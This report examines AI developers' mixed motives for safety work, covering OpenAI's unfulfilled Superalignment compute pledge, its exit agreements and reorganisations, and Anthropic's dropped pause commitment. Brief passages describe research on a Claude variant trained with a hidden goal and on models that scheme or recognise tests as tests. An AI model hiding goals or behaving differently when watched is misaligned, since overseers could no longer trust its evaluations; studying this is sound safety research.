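# Mixed motives in AI companies' safety work, and what they mean for outside scrutiny

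## What frontier developers want from safety work, and why it is hard to tell from outside

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best in existence. The companies earn money by selling access to these models, and they also employ safety teams to study how the models could do harm. These teams test new systems before release, build safeguards and research alignment, the problem of getting a model to do what people intend.

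Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a meeting of such a team at Anthropic in July 2023. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist, wanted to build a version of Claude, the company's chatbot, with a secret goal (to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible) and then test whether standard training removed the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him not to assume the answer. Anthropic had let a journalist listen to what reads like an ordinary lab meeting, so the meeting was both research and publicity. The journalist could not have learned from anything said there how much the company cared about each.

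External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine how it manages risk. Some are non-profits, such as METR in California, and others belong to governments. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models and found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

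People use the terms "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, so this report defines them here. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model or of the organisation behind it. For example, an evaluator might set a model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. If a developer announces how much computing power it used to train a model, someone could verify the figure by comparing it with the data centre's records. An audit does both, against stated criteria and with information the public can't see. An auditor might take a company's written policy on when a model is too dangerous to release, read the internal test results, interview the staff who made the decision, and report whether the company followed its policy. Audits vary in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale,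 the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence each kind justifies.

Outside scrutiny is useful even though a company's own staff know more, because the company that decides whether a model is safe enough also profits from releasing it. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and they describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. That pressure can exist even if everyone involved is sincere. How much damage it does depends on what the company wants from its safety work.

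### Four motives

The companies say their main motive is concern about harm. Anthropic's seven founders say they left OpenAI to build a company around safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. A company that acts on such fears should spend money on safety where no customer would notice, tell rivals about the dangers it finds, and hold back a product when the tests go badly.

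One motive for safety work is reputation. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) says a good reputation for safety probably makes it easier to attract talent and customers. Investors and legislators also watch how companies handle safety, and legislators who believe the companies have it under control have less reason to pass a law. If reputation is the main motive, we would expect companies to publicize their safety work and be slow to disclose bad news. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, quotes a former OpenAI policy researcher as saying that publishing a problem was "much harder" without a solution.

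These audiences don't all want to hear the same thing. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* focuses on the warnings, which fill nearly a third of the document and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same document, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both readings can be right, since long risk sections are common in such filings, and language that reassures shareholders may put off recruits.

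Companies also have a commercial interest in speed, revenue and trade secrets. Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. A company that cares mainly about sales should still do a good deal of safety work, provided the work improves the product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it towards answers they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, as Delaney and colleagues note, and it also made chatbots more helpful. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues more generally that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that avoiding disaster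 requires the same thing. The commercial motive should stop supporting safety work when that work delays a launch, gives away a method, or doesn't help paying customers. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. It has also said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. It is hard to tell whether that is a lot or a little, since nobody knows what share a wholly committed company would choose.

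Security is the motive outsiders most easily forget. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. Anthropic warns investors about theft by foreign states and by insiders, including people who take jobs there under false identities. Some findings are themselves dangerous, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon is partly a set of instructions. A company worried about these risks should give few people access and cut sensitive passages from what it publishes, but a company guarding trade secrets or hiding an embarrassing result would do the same.

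### One act, several explanations

In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the company judged the model too good at cyberattacks for general release and gave access only to selected technology partners, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. Fear of harm and security both explain this decision well. But in announcing it, Anthropic also told customers and investors that it had built something extraordinarily capable, and the partners were organisations a company would want as clients. An observer could plausibly explain the decision by any of the four motives.

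It is also hard to tell why companies leave safety research unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* is confident that the leading companies keep some of it to themselves, but much less sure why. A company may want to be the only one with a safe product, or to be ready before its rivals when the law tightens. A technique may be so expensive to use that publishing it would invite awkward questions. Or the researchers may simply be busy, and the paper suggests that most work goes unpublished for reasons of this sort. Publishing some results would also help attackers, or help competitors improve their models faster.

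Even when a company helps its rivals make their models safer, outsiders can't conclude that it cares about more than itself, because a self-interested company also has a reason to prevent its competitors' accidents. Anthropic tells its investors, in a passage that appears in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a serious accident with any company's model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation to the whole industry.

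A company's motives are also hard to judge because the people in it can want different things from safety work. A researcher may join a safety programme to prevent a catastrophe, while the executive who approves its budget may want a selling point and an investor may want it not to slow anything down. Accounts from people who have worked at the same company differ too. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that the company publishes most of its research on extreme risks. Steven Adler, who used to work there, met pushback on several projects when he tried to draw attention to such risks. Gao has added that his own freedom might not be typical, so both accounts may be accurate.

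In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) examines signals of good intent, meaning anything observable that others use to judge whether a developer's work benefits society. She concludes that such a signal can mislead even when no one meant to deceive, because the people who send it may have no single intention. Outsiders can therefore doubt a company's safety claims without accusing its researchers of lying.

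### Why costly acts tell more

Rosenstock asks how hard a signal is to fake, meaning to send without doing what it stands for. A statement of principles is easy to fake. This hurts careful companies as well as the public. Brundage and colleagues point out that careful companies bear the higher costs of real precautions, while careless rivals can make similar claims for less money. Signals that are easy to fake also leave room for safetywashing, which means presenting work as progress on safety when it does little to reduce risk.

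The economist Michael Spence worked out the remedy in 1973 for a different problem, in which employers can't see which applicants are able. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) briefly summarizes his solution. If an employer pays more to people with a certain level of education, able applicants will get that education and less able ones won't, provided it is sufficiently more costly for the less able. An expense that is equally burdensome for everyone and brings the same reward can't distinguish between them. Safety work may well cost both types of AI company the same amount of money, but a committed company also values the lower chance of harm, while a company that wants only the credit has to recover the whole cost through credit.

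An observer can learn much more about a company's motives from a demanding action than from an easy one, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the observer thinks a company is equally likely to be committed, meaning that it would reduce risk even if nobody were watching, or image-driven. The company publishes a set of safety principles, which takes little effort and which 90% of committed companies and 80% of image-driven ones do. The observer updates by multiplying the odds by the ratio of those two rates. Even odds times 90/80 gives 1.125 to 1, so the probability that the company is committed rises only from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose the company instead does something much more demanding, which half of committed companies and one in ten image-driven ones would do. The ratio is 5, so even odds become 5 to 1 and the probability rises to about 83%.

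| Act | Committed companies that do it | Image-driven companies that do it | Chance the company is committed, if it does it | Chance, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Costly | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Costly, under outside pressure | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

It would take fourteen cheap acts to match the evidence from the one costly act, even if the cheap acts were independent. They aren't, because a company that is good at publicity will tend to produce all of them. The absence of the costly act (last column) lowers the estimate but doesn't prove bad faith, since half of the committed companies fail to do it. The result also depends on the starting estimate, and a sceptic who begins at one in five reaches only about 56% after the costly act.

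A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four kinds. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, so that its reputation suffers if it backs down. It can sink money at the start, for instance into testing facilities. It can take on a continuing burden, such as letting outsiders check its systems year after year (embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for a period, would be an example). Or it can pay up front for something that may earn the money back, such as models whose workings people can interpret. The public commitment is the weak signal here, because the company loses nothing unless it breaks the commitment and somebody outside can see that it has.

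The clearest recent test came in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Amodei was prepared to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in federal contracts. The next day the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and designated the company a supply chain risk. The refusal looks like the expensive act in the example, but within days Claude passed ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* overstates the case when it calls the refusal the company's "only option" on the grounds that Anthropic had built its name on safety and might gain the trust of cautious business customers. The supply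 chain designation was a serious penalty, and nobody could have counted on the downloads. Still, if three in ten image-driven companies in Anthropic's position would have refused, instead of one in ten, the refusal raises the observer's confidence in the company's sincerity only to about 63%.

Outside pressure can make it impossible to infer a company's motive from what it gives up for safety. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the US government reportedly requested the limits that OpenAI placed on the release of its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026. Without knowing that, an observer might have seen the limits as restraint at the expense of sales. Even a company that cares only about its image will make the sacrifice when a government, a large customer or its own staff would make refusing even worse for it.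 The last row of the table gives rough numbers for this effect. In the extreme case, where pressure makes every company comply, the act is no evidence of motive, though it may still make the world safer.

### Profit maximisers or people with convictions

Some people argue that trying to sort out these motives is mostly wasted effort. Staying at the frontier takes enormous amounts of computing power, and the investors and cloud companies that can pay for it expect a return. On this view, they won't keep funding a developer that might withhold a finished product out of altruism when they could fund a less scrupulous one that would release its product. Even a company with sincere founders must therefore act like a profit maximiser or lose its place at the frontier, and its charters and safety policies will last only as long as they don't reduce profits much. When OpenAI's board dismissed its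 chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered jobs to him and to the staff who wanted to follow, and he returned to his post within days.

Anthropic's finances give this view some support. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reports that the company has committed to spending around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* describes the central paradox of the prospectus, that Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. This makes the company's motives hard to judge from outside, because a company that believed this would build much the same thing as one that only wanted to sell the most powerful model.

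Companies' decisions also depend on the people who make them, and the people at these companies are unusual. Delaney and colleagues observe that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic when they began, and that the values of leaders and employees may produce more safety research than corporate incentives would. They left values out of their own analysis because it was unclear how values would affect the choice of research, and because rising stakes might make the companies more profit-driven. Employees also have some leverage, since they are hard to replace and can leave for a rival. During the Pentagon dispute, staff at competing companies signed open letters supporting Anthropic, and Altman told his employees that OpenAI would push for the same limits, according to Fortune (2026).

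Voting control also matters. At Anthropic, a single special share gives the founders, acting together, 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so investors can't simply order the company to hurry. It also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could afford to go slower for a while. Whether this independence is reassuring depends on the founders. As the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains, public shareholders will have no say in how the company runs and must trust seven people to keep doing the right thing.

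The profit view is strongest as a forecast of what happens when a constraint starts to limit what a company can do. The refusal in February makes it hard to maintain the stronger claim that convictions never matter. The two views barely disagree about technical research, since a profit maximiser also wants reliable models. They disagree about acts that reduce revenue or give power to outsiders, such as keeping an expensive promise to a safety team, stopping a training run while rivals continue, letting an evaluator publish an unwelcome finding, or accepting a law with penalties.

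## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the promised fifth of its computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a safety team called Superalignment and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, within four years. Existing methods rely on people to judge a model's answers, so they should stop working once people can no longer tell which answers are good. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on a huge scale. This would require automated searches for bad behaviour and a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge, perhaps with other models helping to judge them. The team also planned to check its methods by deliberately training misaligned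 models and seeing whether its tests caught them.

OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem, where "compute" means computing power. It was less clear who would get it. In the opening lines, OpenAI introduced the team and then promised the 20% to "this effort", but in a later paragraph it called the team its main bet in basic research and said many other teams would contribute. OpenAI was clearer about the purpose, describing the team's work as an addition to what it already did to make current products like ChatGPT safe.

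News reports soon left out the words "to date". The South China Morning Post described the pledge as covering power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", and NBC Los Angeles later gave the figure as 20% of the company's computing power. Both versions describe a larger commitment if the company keeps buying chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount" in a post that appears in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

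Most of OpenAI's existing alignment researchers joined the team. The team published its first results that December, in a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for human supervisors, and the stronger one for a future system more capable than they are.

### How the team ended

By the time the paper came out, the team had in effect lost one of its leaders. Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, had voted in November to dismiss Altman, and he gave up his seat when Altman returned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing people familiar with the team, that Sutskever never came back to work and had no further part in directing the team. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a team member and ally of Sutskever, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over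 Information Leaks*.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person). Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Two days later, he wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

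Leike complained about compute under his own name, but the details come from anonymous sources. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that the leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

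Kahn's six sources agree on the central point, and a named co-leader said something similar, so their account is hard to dismiss. Still, researchers in most teams probably want more chips than they get, and Kahn cites no budget or written request that would show how large the gap was. His sources also disagreed about when the shortage began. One said it had existed from the start. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman, by which time the team had lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its share.

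### A promise nobody could check

According to one of Kahn's sources, even the team didn't know how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company owns 10,000 chips when it makes the promise and 100,000 by the fourth year. If the promise means a fifth of the original fleet, it covers 2,000 chips. By the fourth year, that is only 2% of the company's chips, even though the company has taken none back. The table compares this reading with three others, measured in chip-years (one chip running for one year).

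| What the promise means | Year 1 (10,000 chips) | Year 2 (20,000) | Year 3 (50,000) | Year 4 (100,000) | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the current fleet, every year | 2,000 (20%) | 4,000 (20%) | 10,000 (20%) | 20,000 (20%) | 36,000 |
| A fifth of the original fleet, every year | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (10%) | 2,000 (4%) | 2,000 (2%) | 8,000 |
| A fifth of the original fleet for one year, spread evenly over four | 500 (5%) | 500 (2.5%) | 500 (1%) | 500 (0.5%) | 2,000 |
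| The same total, mostly at the end | 100 (1%) | 100 (0.5%) | 100 (0.2%) | 1,700 (1.7%) | 2,000 |

The most generous reading of the promise requires eighteen times as much computing power as the least generous. If the company provides most of that computing power at the end, its safety team can go three years with 1% of the chips or less while executives truthfully say they are keeping their word. OpenAI's four-year period ends in July 2027.

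Even if everyone had agreed on one reading of the pledge, an outsider couldn't have calculated whether OpenAI kept it. OpenAI didn't say how much compute it had secured by July 2023, or whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It set no schedule and named nobody outside the company to read its records of which team used which chips. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety at least refers to a stated total and period, though nobody outside the company has confirmed it either.

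In a letter of 22 July (US Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge and, if so, what steps it was taking. They asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving a number by saying yes. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research "over multiple years", in the words of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

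Altman went further the next day, saying in a post that NDTV reproduced that OpenAI had committed the previous July to giving at least 20% of its computing power to "safety efforts across the entire company". The July announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence and treated the safety of current products as separate work. Under Altman's version, the chips that run a filter for harmful ChatGPT answers could count towards the 20%, and OpenAI might meet much of the pledge with spending it would have done anyway.

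### Equity in exchange for silence

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their equity. People leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement or lose equity they had already earned, which for some was potentially worth millions of dollars. The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

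Vox revealed these terms in the week that Sutskever and Leike left. Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Leaked documents later showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers with such terms, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported. The signatures show that he formally approved the terms, but they don't prove that he lied, since a chief executive may well sign a page he hasn't read.

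On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. It apologised and said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed that the company had also released most former employees from the clause, except where it had promised not to disparage them in return. Five senators later asked OpenAI to rule out barring critics from tender offers, the private sales in which employees can turn their equity into cash. In a separate letter, Senator Grassley raised concerns that OpenAI's agreements were keeping staff from making legally protected disclosures to regulators.

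While the clauses were in force, outsiders could learn little from how people left. A researcher who left quietly might have been content, or might have been alarmed but unwilling to give up most of their savings.

### The reorganisations since 2024

More safety staff left over the summer of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, estimated in an interview with Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the people working on AGI safety had gone by August. They included prominent figures such as the co-founder John Schulman.

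In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* says that other departments absorbed the team. Brundage wrote that no frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. He is also the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, so its warnings about pressure on safety teams come from someone who worked at OpenAI for six years and left partly unhappy.

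OpenAI's Preparedness team tracks whether the company's models could contribute to catastrophes such as biological attacks. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became what he described as an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over governance. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* indicates that the company still had a head of Preparedness in July.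 Both accounts could be roughly right if the team kept its name and its head while most of the work moved elsewhere, but no public evidence settles the question.

The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was less serious than it sounds. Despite its name, the team was not a successor to Superalignment. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that it had only seven employees, all of whom moved to other teams. The change became public in February 2026 (Panda 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*). Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist and left the company that summer.

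In July 2026 OpenAI made a larger change, putting its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. According to The Next Web, which drew on a staff memo reported by Wired, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, left the same month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the head of ethics among those who left. But the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left in the same wave, so it would be a mistake to read all of it as a purge of people who cared about safety. The list also predates the three dismissals of October 2026, which had a different background.

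### Did OpenAI mean it?

Leike and Sutskever, who would run the team, signed the 2023 announcement as its authors, and there is little reason to doubt that they meant it. But other executives controlled the chips, and the promise could lapse without anyone deciding to break it, because each quarter some other use looked more urgent. On this reading, the team lost an internal contest, and lost it badly after Sutskever's failed move against Altman. One source complicates this account by saying that the shortage was there from the start. If that is right, the team was losing even while Sutskever sat on the board.

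A more cynical reading is that OpenAI wanted recruits and a good name. The announcement was partly a job advertisement, with links to open posts and an appeal to machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment. A company that wanted only attention would also have had no reason to define the 20% or track it. But sincere people in a hurry forget to define things too, and a pure publicity exercise hardly needed the chief scientist and a sizeable research team for most of a year. Announcing the figure cost OpenAI little. The costly signal, in the sense of the earlier example, would have been handing over the chips, which by most accounts didn't happen.

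OpenAI's defenders can say that safety research belongs close to the models the company is building. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued along these lines after Leike resigned, calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, takes the possibility seriously while granting that critics have good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who sit with a product team see problems early and can get them fixed, whereas a separate group is easy to ignore. But they also take on that team's deadlines, and there may be nobody left whose job is to worry about systems that don't exist yet. This argument could explain why OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, but not why the company had refused it chips in the months before.

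The later publications of OpenAI's safety staff count against the harsher versions of the first two readings. In 2025, for instance, they and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, published work on training models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They found that the training greatly reduced covert behaviour, but that models sometimes identified the tests as tests, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. A company that cared only about its image would have been tempted to omit the second finding. OpenAI was still publishing regularly in late 2026, although the items on its *Safety* page range from a system for stopping AI workloads to a cybersecurity model and protections for teenagers. Work on any of these might count towards the pledge as Altman worded it.

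The evidence best fits the explanation that the people who made the promise meant it, but the executives in charge of the budget never allocated the computing power. OpenAI still gained recruits and goodwill from the promise, and outsiders had no way to tell in 2023 that no allocation backed it.

### What gives a safety team power

A safety team can't do much without a computing budget that it controls. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team was well known, but the team still had to request chips every quarter, and those requests could be refused. A fixed amount of computing power that the team could use without further permission would have helped it more than the promise of a larger share.

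A safety team's say over releases also matters, and Superalignment's announcement did not give the team one. The Safety Advisory Group came closer to having one. In April 2025 OpenAI's spokesperson said that Agarwal, as the group's chair, was in charge of deciding which safeguards a model needed. The company did not publish the names of the other members. A week earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, a description the spokesperson called unfair. If the report was accurate, the right to object was weaker than it looked, because staff had little time to find problems. OpenAI's pauses in training during 2026 show that the company can stop work over safety, but a pause ordered by top executives is little evidence of whether the safety staff could have ordered it themselves.

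Finally, a team needs a route to the board that doesn't depend on one person. Superalignment lost its route in November 2023, when its co-leader lost his board seat. In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, at first with Altman as a member. By September he had left it, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and board member, had become its chair. That made the committee more independent of management, but by April 2025 only two of the five staff specialists who joined it at the start were still in the same or similar jobs. Since the merger of July 2026 the safety teams have reported to an executive who also runs research. Unless safety staff report to the committee directly, bad news about a model has to pass through the people responsible for building it.

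## The pause Anthropic promised and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI never defined its promise of computing power. In September 2023 Anthropic made a much more specific promise, to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The promise was part of Anthropic's frontier safety framework. Such a framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them.

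These frameworks consist largely of if-then rules. The developer picks an ability that would be dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and decides which safeguards a model with that ability would need. It then tests its models for the ability as they improve. If a model has it and the safeguards are ready, the developer turns them on and continues. If the safeguards aren't ready, the decision is harder, because waiting costs money and rivals may not wait.

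### The 2023 promise

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, which showed only early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 would cover a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that completed half of a set of tasks meant to reveal early signs of self-replication. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at great expense. It could release the model only after experts had spent dozens of hours on each topic trying and failing to get dangerous help from it.

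Models can improve a lot between tests, so Anthropic built in a margin. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more chips. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the level it was worried about. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, so the tests trigger at 10. A model that doesn't trigger them at 9 units is tested again at 36, well short of 60.

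If a model triggered the tests before the security measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and work out whether the tests had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training could resume only once the measures were in place. If the model had already passed it, the company had to lock down the weights at once, and its senior executives had to consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

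In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not relax its levels just because other companies' models were dangerous too. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent, but not for ordinary commercial rivalry. It said it would consult governments before using the exception. But the company could amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps to oversee the company.

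Anthropic used that power several times before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, and admitted to small breaches, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, when it first activated level 3 safeguards, it decided that the security standard for that level did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level lay elsewhere. None of these changes removed the promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

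### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's promise to pause. The new version took effect on 24 February, the same month the company refused the Pentagon's demands.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model is dangerous and the safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic has no general duty to pause |
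| Rivals are less careful | No excuse, outside an extreme emergency | Can remove the duty to delay |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | A condition of going ahead | Mostly public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
| Published evidence | Test results, where possible | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company hasn't abandoned its existing safeguards, but it has given up its promise to pause at the higher levels, where it would be most likely to need to.

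Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay until it can too. Neither situation covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is when a company would be under the most pressure to cut corners.

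Anthropic does promise to explain itself if it goes ahead partly because other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway. It must set out the comparison in a Risk Report, and the board and the trust must approve the report if that argument plays a major role. An outside reviewer has to see the report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. At first, people inside Anthropic's governance decided whether both conditions applied. Version 3.2, in April, let the trust request a review and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1 had already clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Anthropic had always had that freedom, and it gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

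### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answers

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite. First, it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly and grown more interested in competitiveness. Third, some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

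These rest on the argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do research on the most advanced models. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. But Anthropic conceded in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

Critics mainly answer that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Whether it did break them depends on what it promised. Anthropic never said the policy was permanent, it followed its own procedure for amendments, and no public evidence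 shows that it was already required to pause. But recruits, legislators and rivals had reason to take the commitment seriously for over two years, and the company had specifically said that careless competitors were no excuse.

I.e. the competitive argument was available in 2023, and Anthropic considered it and rejected it.

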